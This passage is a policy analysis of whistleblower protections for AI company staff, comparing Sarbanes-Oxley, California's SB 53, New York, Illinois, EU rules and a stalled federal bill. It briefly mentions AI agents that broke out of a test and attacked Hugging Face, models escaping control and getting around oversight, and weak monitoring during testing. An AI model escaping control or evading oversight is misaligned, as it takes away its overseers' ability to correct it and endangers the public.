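Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same two steps, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*. In that 2024 case, the Supreme Court unanimously held that a whistleblower does not have to prove "retaliatory intent". Employment Law Worldview's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds SOX Whistleblowers Not Required to Show Retaliatory Intent* explains that the bank UBS could not have defended itself by showing that it acted against its employee because it believed he would be happier in a different kind of job. California may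 be slightly stricter for whistleblowers. Kruger accepted that the state's statute requires retaliatory intent, although whistleblowing need not be the only reason for the employer's decision.

The other two laws are less favourable to employees. New York's statute gives employers a defence if they acted on grounds other than the protected report, and does not require them to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Dodd-Frank forbids retaliation "because of" a report, but its retaliation section does not set out the two-step test, so an employee cannot be sure the test will apply.

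Even the stronger test leaves AI companies a plausible defence. Safety staff handle confidential material every day, so a company looking for an independent reason to dismiss one may find a genuine breach of its rules. An employee who reports to a regulator and then talks to a newspaper makes the defence easier, because the company can say it acted only on the newspaper conversation, which is unprotected. If the company proves this in California, the employee recovers nothing, and a 2025 court ruling bars them from recovering lawyers' fees as well.

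An employee who wins can recover much more than the $10,000 penalty. LawAI calls that sum meagre for a company with over $500 million in revenue, but thinks a lawsuit for damages could deter retaliation. Employees also have longer to sue than under Sarbanes-Oxley, with three years in California and two in New York.

### Arbitration

Many employers require new staff to agree that a private arbitrator, instead of a judge and jury, will decide any future dispute. Arbitration can be faster and cheaper, but the hearing is usually private and the losing side has few grounds for appeal.

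Sarbanes-Oxley makes advance agreements to arbitrate unenforceable, but only for claims under its whistleblower section. Neither the California nor the New York statute contains a similar ban, and federal law generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements. An employee who has signed a valid one may therefore be unable to use the right to a jury trial in New York's law.

An employee who has signed an arbitration agreement can still report to a regulator, but the agreement affects how a retaliation dispute is handled and what outsiders can learn about it. A lawsuit can produce sworn testimony and internal emails that a journalist or legislator can cite, while arbitration may leave no public record. Sayidali and colleagues argue that companies use arbitration clauses to keep disputes hidden from the public, and the AI whistleblower bills in Congress would ban these clauses.

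### What changes when an AI company lists its shares

Sarbanes-Oxley applies once a company has registered its shares for trading or must file regular reports with the SEC. Several AI developers now meet that condition. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which has been listed for many years. SpaceX, which operates the chatbot Grok, went public in June 2026. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

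OpenAI is still private, so Sarbanes-Oxley probably does not help the three safety researchers it dismissed in autumn 2026. The company filed confidentially for a listing in June but had not decided when to go ahead (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). In September Altman said that the listing would have to wait until 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). In November the company's president, Greg Brockman, said only that it would go public when the time was right.

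Because of the listing, federal law now protects Anthropic's staff when they report suspected shareholder fraud internally, even if they never contact the SEC. They also get the two-step burden of proof and the ban on forced arbitration for those claims.

The listing may also bring some safety concerns under Sarbanes-Oxley, because a public company regularly makes statements to investors. Suppose an AI company told investors that it tested every model for dangerous abilities before release, and an engineer knew that it had skipped the tests for an important product. The engineer could reasonably suspect fraud and report it. But if the company had told investors that it did little testing, the engineer would have much less to report under the law, even if the model was dangerous.

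Shareholders who learn of a problem can sell their shares or sue, but at Anthropic they cannot outvote the seven co-founders, who jointly control 50.1% of the vote. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors.

A public listing also weakens the kind of threat OpenAI made in 2024 to exclude a former employee from its tender offers. Once shares trade publicly, their owners can usually sell without the company's invitation. Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell, although employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day.

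## What do laws written for AI add?

California's SB 53 adds two things to the general law. It lets some employees of frontier developers report a catastrophic danger even when nobody has broken a law. It also turns the largest developers' published safety promises into legal duties, so any employee can report a breach. The second change probably matters more. New York's AI law has no whistleblower section. Illinois has copied most of California's, starting in January 2027, and the European Union has extended its general whistleblower rules to its AI Act.

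### Two tiers of employee

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train, or have begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue count as "large" frontier developers and have extra duties. The whistleblower rules are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the state's Labor Code, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws.

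Under SB 53, "covered employees" are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report either a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Other staff can report only breaches, and they have to rely on section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 expressly leaves in place.

It is unclear how many people belong to the first group. LawAI thinks it probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could limit it to the team that deals with catastrophic risks. Security engineers have a fairly good case for being included, because part of their job is to prevent unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), which the Labor Code counts as a critical safety incident if it leads to loss of property. The separate definition for incidents that companies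 must report to the state requires death or bodily injury.

The Labor Code definition does not mention former employees, while New York's general law expressly includes them. Someone who resigns and then writes to the Attorney General therefore can't be sure that SB 53 would protect them.

### When is a danger catastrophic?

A covered employee who reports a lawful danger needs reasonable cause to believe that it meets all of these conditions:

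1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. It could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
3. The harm would come from a single incident.
4. In that incident, a model would do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escape its developer's or user's control; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
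5. The resulting danger to public health or safety is "specific and substantial".

The law excludes some risks that would otherwise qualify, including those from information already publicly available in similar form and those from lawful federal government activity. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects to the federal exclusion because lawful government activity can be deadly, as the atomic tests in Nevada were.

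The list also leaves out some serious harms. LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by a human doesn't count, however large. A chatbot that contributed to hundreds of separate suicides would probably not qualify either, because the deaths would not come from a single incident and encouraging self-harm isn't on the list.

The whistleblower rules in SB 53 cover more models than the rest of the law. They apply to any general-purpose "foundation model" that a frontier developer builds, including ones too small to count as frontier models.

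### Who can receive the report

A covered employee can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside researchers, even when the danger is imminent.

Luskin asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, and whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The first question hardly matters. SB 53 elsewhere requires California's Attorney General to publish figures on these reports, so the term almost certainly means the state official, and the US Attorney General would be a federal authority anyway. The question about Congress matters more because legislators have made so much use of AI employees' reports. LawAI also thinks "federal authority" may exclude members of Congress.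 Until a court decides, SB 53 may not protect a covered employee who reports a danger that breaks no law directly to a congressional office.

The list also omits the Office of Emergency Services, although companies must send their own incident reports there. Employees can still report a breach of the law to that office under section 1102.5, because it is a government agency.

Covered employees can use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. Officials must keep the identities of the caller and the employer confidential during their initial review, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). LawAI's complaint that the outside channels have no confidentiality requirements therefore does not hold for the hotline.

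It is less clear what the state would do with a report of a danger that breaks no law. LawAI argues that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken a law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Expertise is another problem. *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, by Ganz and Koch, cites a survey of frontier company employees in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, ran the survey, and the article does not give the number of respondents. The Attorney General's office has since said it is hiring an AI expert.

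State officials can also pass a covered employee's report to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. This gives employees a lawful route to politicians, but an official decides whether the report reaches them. The report, like companies' incident reports, is exempt from public records requests.

### Five people at one company

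Suppose a large frontier developer in San Francisco is about to release a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Five people consider writing to California's Attorney General.

1. **A safety researcher who fears 60 deaths.** The researcher tests whether models can help with weapons, so they are almost certainly a covered employee, and the expected harm is above the threshold. SB 53 protects the report if they have reasonable grounds for it, such as test results.
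2. **The same researcher, who fears 49 deaths.** On deaths alone, the danger is too small and SB 53 doesn't protect a report of it. But the threshold also counts serious injuries, and the wording seems to allow adding the two together. If so, 49 deaths and two serious injuries would be enough, and an attack that killed 49 people would usually injure others.
3. **A salesperson who fears 60 deaths.** The danger is large enough, but the salesperson has no responsibility for safety and is probably not a covered employee. They could tell the researcher, who could then report it with protection, but SB 53 would not stop the company from punishing the salesperson for raising the matter.
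4. **A contractor who fears 60 deaths.** The contractor may do the same tests as the researcher, but SB 53 protects only employees. Ganz and Koch think a good lawyer could argue that it covers certain contractors. The case is harder for staff of an outside evaluation organisation, whom the company can also bind with a non-disclosure agreement.
5. **Any employee who reports a false statement in the published safety framework.** Suppose the framework says the company has tested the model for biological risks, and a receptionist learns that it skipped the tests. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, so section 1102.5 protects the receptionist's report. A statement made reasonably and in good faith does not break the rule, but an employee who reasonably suspected otherwise would still have protection.

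The salesperson therefore has better protection for reporting a skipped test than for reporting that the model might kill 60 people. Both the salesperson and the researcher who fears 49 deaths could gain protection for reporting those risks by connecting them to a broken promise in the framework.

Nobody can reliably forecast whether an attack would kill 49 people or 60, and LawAI worries that this uncertainty will discourage people from reporting. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. This overstates the burden, because an employee needs only reasonable cause for their belief. A researcher whose honest estimate ran from ten deaths to several hundred would have a good argument, but would have to make it after losing their job, before a judge who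 may know little about AI.

### Reports inside the company

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for anonymously reporting catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53. The company must update the person who made a report every month on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in the report.

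The directors of such a company would struggle to claim that they knew nothing about a reported danger. But the law doesn't define a reasonable process. LawAI notes that a company could put its own lawyers in charge, although they work for the company and not for the whistleblower. It adds that the law doesn't forbid companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters, which may be easy if only a small safety team can use the channel.

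An employee can use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe it. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported concern could therefore use the channel as intended, lose their anonymity and have no claim under the section.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, large or not, to tell covered employees about their rights. The developer can display a notice at work, with an equivalent for new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice every year and make sure they acknowledge it. A company that chooses the yearly notice has to decide which employees are covered. An employee who receives it will have useful evidence if the company later says the law doesn't cover them.

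SB 53 also forbids policies and contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. An exit agreement like OpenAI's old one would be illegal if it stopped a safety researcher from going to the Attorney General. A company could still ask the researcher to promise never to criticise it in public, as long as the contract allowed protected reports. The Public Press notes that the law doesn't address taking back equity. Doing so to punish a protected report would probably count as retaliation, but the law doesn't define that word.

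### What an employee can win

The burden of proof follows the same two-step test that the California Supreme Court applied in Lawson's case against PPG. Under section 1107.1, as published on FindLaw, a court can order the company to pay the lawyers' fees of an employee who wins.

The employee can also ask for a quick court order to halt the retaliation while the case continues. They only need to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the judge must consider whether other employees would be afraid to speak up without the order. The order stays in force during an appeal. But the company can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct, and would presumably argue that leaking to the press counts as unrelated.

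Luskin criticises SB 53 for not spelling out back pay or damages and for setting no time limit for claims. The law also permits forced arbitration. But LawAI thinks an employee could recover damages, and SB 53's remedies are expressly in addition to those in other laws. Those other remedies help most when the report also alleges that a law was broken. An employee who reported only a danger that broke no law might have to fight over what they can recover, though Luskin thinks California's court-made rules against wrongful dismissal could give them a strong claim.

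Section 1102.5 sets the $10,000 civil penalty, which LawAI reads as the maximum fine for retaliation here too. A large developer that publishes a false statement about its safety framework can be penalized up to $1 million. The fine for retaliating against an employee who reports that statement could therefore be one hundredth as large, not counting anything the employee wins in court.

### How the bill shrank

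State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his broader AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The April 2025 version of SB 53 would have let any employee report a catastrophic danger, including cyberattacks, whether or not a human directed them. The threshold was more than 100 people killed or seriously injured. A later version also protected contractors, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

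Lawmakers made the main cuts in early September 2025, days before the final vote. They limited danger reports to covered employees and removed contractors altogether. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among changes meant "to address opposition concerns". Other listed changes dropped the independent audit requirement and cut the maximum penalty for breaking the transparency rules from $10 million to $1 million.

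It isn't clear who asked for which change. Wiener's spokesman said the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said that AI companies were worried about trade secrets and bad publicity, and that protecting too many people would make unfair use of the law more likely. The concern about secrets is reasonable, but it is a weak argument for excluding contractors. The law protects reports only to officials and people inside the company, and a contractor who tells the Attorney General about a danger reveals no more than an employee who does the same.

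### Is the protection an illusion?

The Public Press concluded that SB 53 only appears to protect whistleblowers. It compared the law with federal rules for aviation, cars and railways, which protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard. The Signals Network, which supports technology whistleblowers, backed an early draft but called its later narrowing "concerning".

SB 53 lets covered employees report a *risk* of catastrophe or a breach of SB 53 itself, and neither requires anyone to have been hurt. The newspaper is therefore mistaken when it objects that employees have protection only after someone has been hurt, unless they predict a catastrophe. It bases this objection on the fact that most kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm, but SB 53 uses that term to decide which employees are covered, not what they can report. The newspaper's criticisms about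 contractors, ordinary employees and the high threshold are sound.

The best reply is that the transparency rules give every employee much more to report. Under section 1102.5, staff can now tell a manager or government agency that a large developer has:

- failed to follow its own safety framework;
- made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk;
- released a new model without the required report on its risks;
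- failed to report a critical safety incident within 15 days.

This partly fills the gap that the signatories of the Right to Warn letter complained about. If a large developer's framework promises safety tests like those in Jacob Hilton's example, skipping them is now illegal and any employee can report it.

The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring during testing might have benefited too. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI promised monitoring in its framework and the employees reasonably believed it was not happening, section 1102.5 would have protected their emails to executives with authority over them, but not their conversations with The New York Times.

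How much this helps depends on what the company has promised, because each developer writes its own framework. A commitment to run a named test before every release is easier to check than a promise to take "appropriate" precautions. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Which companies are covered, and has anyone reported?

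In January 2026, LawAI could identify only one large frontier developer, OpenAI, and one smaller frontier developer, xAI. The Public Press had already described Anthropic as one of the large firms subject to the law. The two could disagree because companies seldom publish how much computing power they use to train a model.

The list is almost certainly longer now. Anthropic and Google easily pass the revenue test, and their newest models very likely exceed the computing threshold. SpaceX, which now operates xAI's chatbot Grok, also has far more than $500 million in revenue. SB 53 does not require a public register, but New York and Illinois, which use the same thresholds as California, will have to publish lists of the large developers that register with them. Their registration rules take effect on 1 January 2027.

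No figures have turned up on how many whistleblower reports California's Attorney General has received under SB 53. The law requires anonymised totals every year from 1 January 2027. These will include only reports from covered employees that the Attorney General has reviewed. They will leave out reports made only inside companies or to federal agencies, and probably those that other employees make under section 1102.5. A low total would therefore be weak evidence that few people have raised concerns.

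### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower protections of its own. An early version protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amendments signed in March 2026 removed this section, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says an earlier amendment had already removed it. None of the amended Act's section headings on the New York State Senate's site is about whistleblowers.

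AI company employees in New York can still use the state's general whistleblower law, which also covers dangers that break no law. In most of the five cases, that law is better than California's SB 53. But it lacks SB 53's additional provisions, such as the anonymous channel and the quarterly reports to directors.

Illinois copied the whistleblower section of California's SB 53 almost word for word in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Both laws require an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents these as going beyond California's rules. Unlike California's law, the Illinois law lets covered employees report a danger to the state's emergency management agency as well as to the Attorney General.

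In Illinois, the general whistleblower law matters more than laws written for AI. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, the state's Whistleblower Act already protects employees who tell a supervisor or government agency about what they believe in good faith to be a substantial and specific danger. The employee doesn't need to work on safety or predict more than 50 casualties.

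The table covers the five cases in each state, assuming the person is employed there and writes to the state's Attorney General. In New York, they would normally have to raise the matter with a supervisor first.

| Who reports | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher who fears 60 deaths | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Safety researcher who fears 49 deaths | Not for the danger alone, unless injuries raise the total above 50 | Protected | Protected |
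| Salesperson who fears 60 deaths | Probably not for the danger alone | Protected | Protected |
| Contractor who fears 60 deaths | Probably not | Protected if an individual contractor | Depends on whether they count as an employee |
| Any employee who reports a false statement in the safety framework | Protected | Protected if the statement breaks a law | Protected if the statement breaks a law; frameworks become compulsory in 2028 |

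California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, therefore gives the weakest protection of the three to people who report a lawful danger.

Illinois also added a sentence to its Whistleblower Act that forbids retaliation against an employee for disclosing, in good faith, any violation of the new AI law. Unlike the Act's main provisions, this one doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure. An employee could argue that it covers disclosures to journalists, which would make it unusually broad. A court might decide that lawmakers meant only the usual recipients, so employees can't yet count on that broader protection.

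### The European Union

The EU's AI Act protects whistleblowers through a general law, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which Article 87 of the Act applies to anyone who reports a breach of the Act. Under the Act's original timetable, this took effect on 2 August 2026. Before then, people who reported a breach were protected only if the breach also fell within an area the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

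The directive protects more people than SB 53, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. LawAI notes that it also covers whistleblowers' family members, which would matter in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. If an employer harms someone who has made a protected report, the employer must prove it had another reason.

The directive can even protect a disclosure to the press, for example if the authorities received a report and failed to act in time, or if the person reasonably believes that the breach poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public. Neither SB 53 nor California's general law has an equivalent.

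However, the report must be about a breach of EU law, so a danger alone isn't enough. Companies that offer the most powerful models in Europe must assess and reduce the serious risks from those models, and an employee could report a failure to do this. It is less certain that the Act would cover a model that a company has used only in its own tests, like the prototype that led the Hugging Face attack.

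The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these companies, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and receive follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The directive's protection for AI Act reports was not due to start until August 2026, so anonymity was the main safeguard for the tool's first users. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models was due to begin the same month.

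Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might take their concerns to the AI Office if no US agency has the expertise to understand them. An engineer in San Francisco can send it a report, but the directive works through EU countries' national laws, so it is unlikely to stop a Californian employer from dismissing the engineer. Section 1102.5 would not protect the engineer if the report concerned only a breach of the AI Act, because it covers reports about violations of American law.

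## What would Congress's AI whistleblower bills change, and why have they stalled?

The main federal bill would let workers report a serious danger from AI to the government or any member of Congress, even if nobody had broken a law. It would also keep their retaliation claims out of forced arbitration. Senators from both parties introduced it in May 2025, but neither chamber appears to have voted on it.

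### Who and what the bill covers

The bill before the US Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792, 2025), would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It would cover almost any business that pays them for work, because it lacks SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue. It would apply to a hospital that used AI to decide which patients to treat first, as well as to OpenAI.

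Workers could report two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse in security that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. Poor protection of a model's weights is the obvious example. An "AI violation" is either of the following:

- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI;
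- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke out of their test by themselves, and nobody stole them. A warning about that risk would therefore fit better under the danger clause than the security clause.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect whistleblowers who reasonably believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the test as good faith, which is a slightly lower standard.

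Whistleblowers could report to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, they could tell a supervisor or anyone else they reasonably believe has the authority to deal with the problem. The bill would also protect people who testify or help in an official investigation.

The bill would explicitly protect disclosures to individual members of Congress, whereas SB 53 leaves it unclear whether they are protected. An OpenAI employee worried about a lawful but dangerous test, for example, could write directly to Representative Casar's office. The bill doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, outside researchers or the public, so it would not have covered Coxon's posts on X or the two OpenAI employees' conversations with The New York Times.

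### A lower threshold than California's, with a catch

The federal bill has no equivalent of SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Its phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal civil servants, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have never read it to require a catastrophe.

Because of this difference, the researcher who fears 49 deaths, the salesperson and the contractor in the California example could all report the danger under the federal bill. The bill could also cover reports about a chatbot that was contributing to many separate suicides, which SB 53 probably excludes. As under New York's law, a general forecast would probably not be specific enough.

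The bill protects reports that a company failed to respond to a danger, but not reports of the danger alone. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, call this wording unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and want Congress to delete it. They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so an employer could claim that almost any action it had taken was appropriate.

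They overstate the burden somewhat, since a reasonable belief on both points would be enough. But the wording creates a problem for first warnings, which are often the most useful and might be the least protected. An engineer who discovers a danger and tells a manager the same day can hardly claim that the company has already failed to respond.

The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring would have had a reasonable case, especially after the executives replied that the tests had to move quickly. The employees could have argued that this reply amounted to a failure to respond. If OpenAI disputed that, a court would have had to decide whether the reply was an appropriate response.

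The bill is narrower than California law in one respect, because the only legal violations it covers are federal ones. It would not protect the receptionist in the California example, who reports a skipped safety test, unless the employer had also broken a federal law or ignored a serious danger. The receptionist could still use California's law, since nothing in S. 1792 overrides it. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws too.

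### What a whistleblower could win

As under Sarbanes-Oxley, a worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor and could later go to court. The burden of proof would also be the same. A worker who won would get their job back, double their lost pay, with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Unlike the SEC's programme, the bill offers no reward for information.

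The bill allows lawsuits for six years after the retaliation, or for three years after the worker learns the important facts. Gitau and colleagues read this as whichever is later, up to a maximum of ten years. But the worker must first file a complaint with the Department of Labor, and for that step the bill borrows the procedure of an aviation whistleblower law, which normally allows only 90 days. Someone who relied on the six-year limit could miss this earlier deadline and lose their claim.

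Workers could not sign away these rights, and employers could not make them go through arbitration before seeking relief. These protections would matter most at private companies such as OpenAI, whose staff are not covered by the similar guarantee in Sarbanes-Oxley.

The bill protects only "lawful" acts of disclosure, so it may not cover some disclosures of trade secrets. Federal law already gives people immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials, but only for reporting suspected violations of law. If an engineer sent confidential test results to a regulator to show that a practice was dangerous but legal, the company might argue that the disclosure was unlawful. A court might well reject this argument, since it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to such disclosures.

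### How the bill got stuck

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. A fourth Democrat, Elissa Slotkin, has since joined them, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. Grassley's office bases its case for the bill on the same complaint about severance and non-disclosure agreements that the OpenAI whistleblowers made to the SEC in 2024. The employees' reports have therefore influenced the bill, though it has not yet become law.

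Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, but the bill went to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, which Bill Cassidy of Louisiana chairs. BillTrack50 still lists that referral as the bill's last action. In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to Cassidy in support of the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. A companion bill went to the House Education and Workforce Committee. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, wrote in *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* that support from both parties improved the bills' chances but that budget negotiations and other priorities could sidetrack them.

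In 2026 Grassley tried two ways around the committee. The first was the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as a bill it must pass, so members try to attach other proposals to it. On 24 June, Grassley and the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons filed an amendment numbered SA 6115, with protections that Sayidali and colleagues describe as nearly identical to those in S. 1792. (They credit the amendment with adding contractors, but the original bill already covered them.)

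The Congressional Record for that day, on GovInfo, lists the amendment as "ordered to lie on the table", which means only that senators could call it up later. It competed with many others, since the same list contains at least 235 amendments to the defence bill. No record of a vote on SA 6115 has turned up, nor has any evidence that its text was in the defence bill as of early December.

Grassley made the second attempt in late September, when he sought to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent before the recess, according to Legal 500. Unanimous consent is the Senate's fastest procedure, but a single senator can block it. The bill was still pending on 5 November, so the attempt failed. It is unclear who objected, what reason they gave, or whether Grassley withdrew the request after learning that someone would object.

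Other AI bills met the same fate that month:

- On 16 September, Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked a bill that would have required a "kill switch" in advanced AI models. Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).
- A Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill from the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.
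- Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, stopped a bill on data centres' energy costs because he wanted a stronger one. The House had passed it by 417 votes to 3 the day before, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*.

No published source links Paul to the blocking of the whistleblower bill, S. 1792, though he also blocked a children's online safety bill just before the recess. His objection to the kill switch applies less well to S. 1792, which imposes no technical requirements on AI developers. The data centre vote also shows that a blocked request is weak evidence of how much support a bill has. Nobody has counted the Senate votes for S. 1792, so it may or may not have a comfortable majority.

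The Senate planned no legislative business between the recess and 9 November, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*. That left less than two months to pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, when unpassed bills expire. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the new Congress and start again with the committees.

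### The trade with preemption

Whistleblower protection has also become part of a larger negotiation over whether states or the federal government should regulate AI. On 2 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, produced a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft includes its own whistleblower protections and combines federal safety duties for frontier developers with preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The FRONTIER Act also combines such duties with preemption.

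The apparent bargain is that AI companies would get one set of national rules, and in return people who value the state laws would get federal duties on those companies and protection for whistleblowers. Obernolte also co-sponsors the House version of the separate whistleblower bill.

The bargain may make the separate bill harder to pass. If whistleblower protection has already become law on its own, legislators who want preemption have less to offer in return. That gives some members a reason to wait for a larger deal, though there is no evidence that this explains what happened in September. Whistleblower groups have resisted the trade. In December 2025, six months before the draft appeared, a coalition of them wrote a letter supporting Grassley's bill and opposing federal preemption, according to the reading list in Gitau and colleagues' analysis.

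Whether such a deal would help whistleblowers depends on its details, as the skipped safety test shows. Today the receptionist can report it in California because SB 53 prohibits false statements about the safety framework. If Congress overrode that rule without replacing it, the receptionist would have no violation to report and would lose protection, even though California's general whistleblower law had not changed. If Congress replaced it with a similar federal duty, receptionists in both California and Texas could report a violation of federal law.

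The scope of the preemption would also matter. A federal law that overrode only AI-specific state rules would probably leave New York's general whistleblower law in place, but it could remove the whistleblower sections in SB 53 and in the Illinois law that copied it.

A voluntary federal system would give whistleblowers less to report. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking frontier developers to submit models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A company that declined would break no law, so an employee reporting the refusal under S. 1792 would have to show a reasonable belief that the company was failing to deal with a serious danger.

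### Gaps that supporters want to close

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch support the bill but argue that it would help people mainly after they had spoken. It would stop a company from using a non-disclosure agreement against someone who had made a protected report, but the company could still write the agreement. They cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The report found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch want Congress to ban such terms outright, as the SEC's Rule 21F-17 does.

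Gitau and colleagues also object that the bill covers only people whom a company pays. They would extend it to anyone who receives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Suppose METR tests a model for OpenAI without payment, and one of its researchers finds that OpenAI has misreported the results. The bill would stop METR from punishing the researcher, who works for METR, but it wouldn't stop OpenAI from ending METR's access in response.

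Narrow definitions have left whistleblowers unprotected before. Gitau and colleagues recount that the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress amended the law in 2010 to include subsidiaries. Outside testers are harder to protect, because reinstatement and double back pay do little for someone who had no job or pay to lose. Sayidali and colleagues accept that a company may also have a fair reason to cut off a tester who breaks its terms of use.

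The third gap is that the bill doubles lost "back pay" without specifying whether this includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. A court that counted only cash would ignore roughly half of a typical engineer's loss. Gitau and colleagues think employees could probably recover vested equity that a company took back, but the law on unvested equity is unsettled. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence to the bill, which is probably the easiest improvement to make.

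Some of their other proposals would bring the bill closer to California law, such as a presumption of retaliation within 90 days and quick court orders to protect a worker during the case. They would also protect staff whose visas depend on their employer, who could lose their right to stay in the country if dismissed, and would allow public disclosure when official channels had failed or the danger was imminent.

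Under the proposed penalties, a company could pay up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or as much as $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. A manager who deliberately retaliated could in some cases go to prison for up to five years. These penalties would deter retaliation far better than California's $10,000 penalty, but they would also give companies a much stronger reason to fight the bill.

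### The case against

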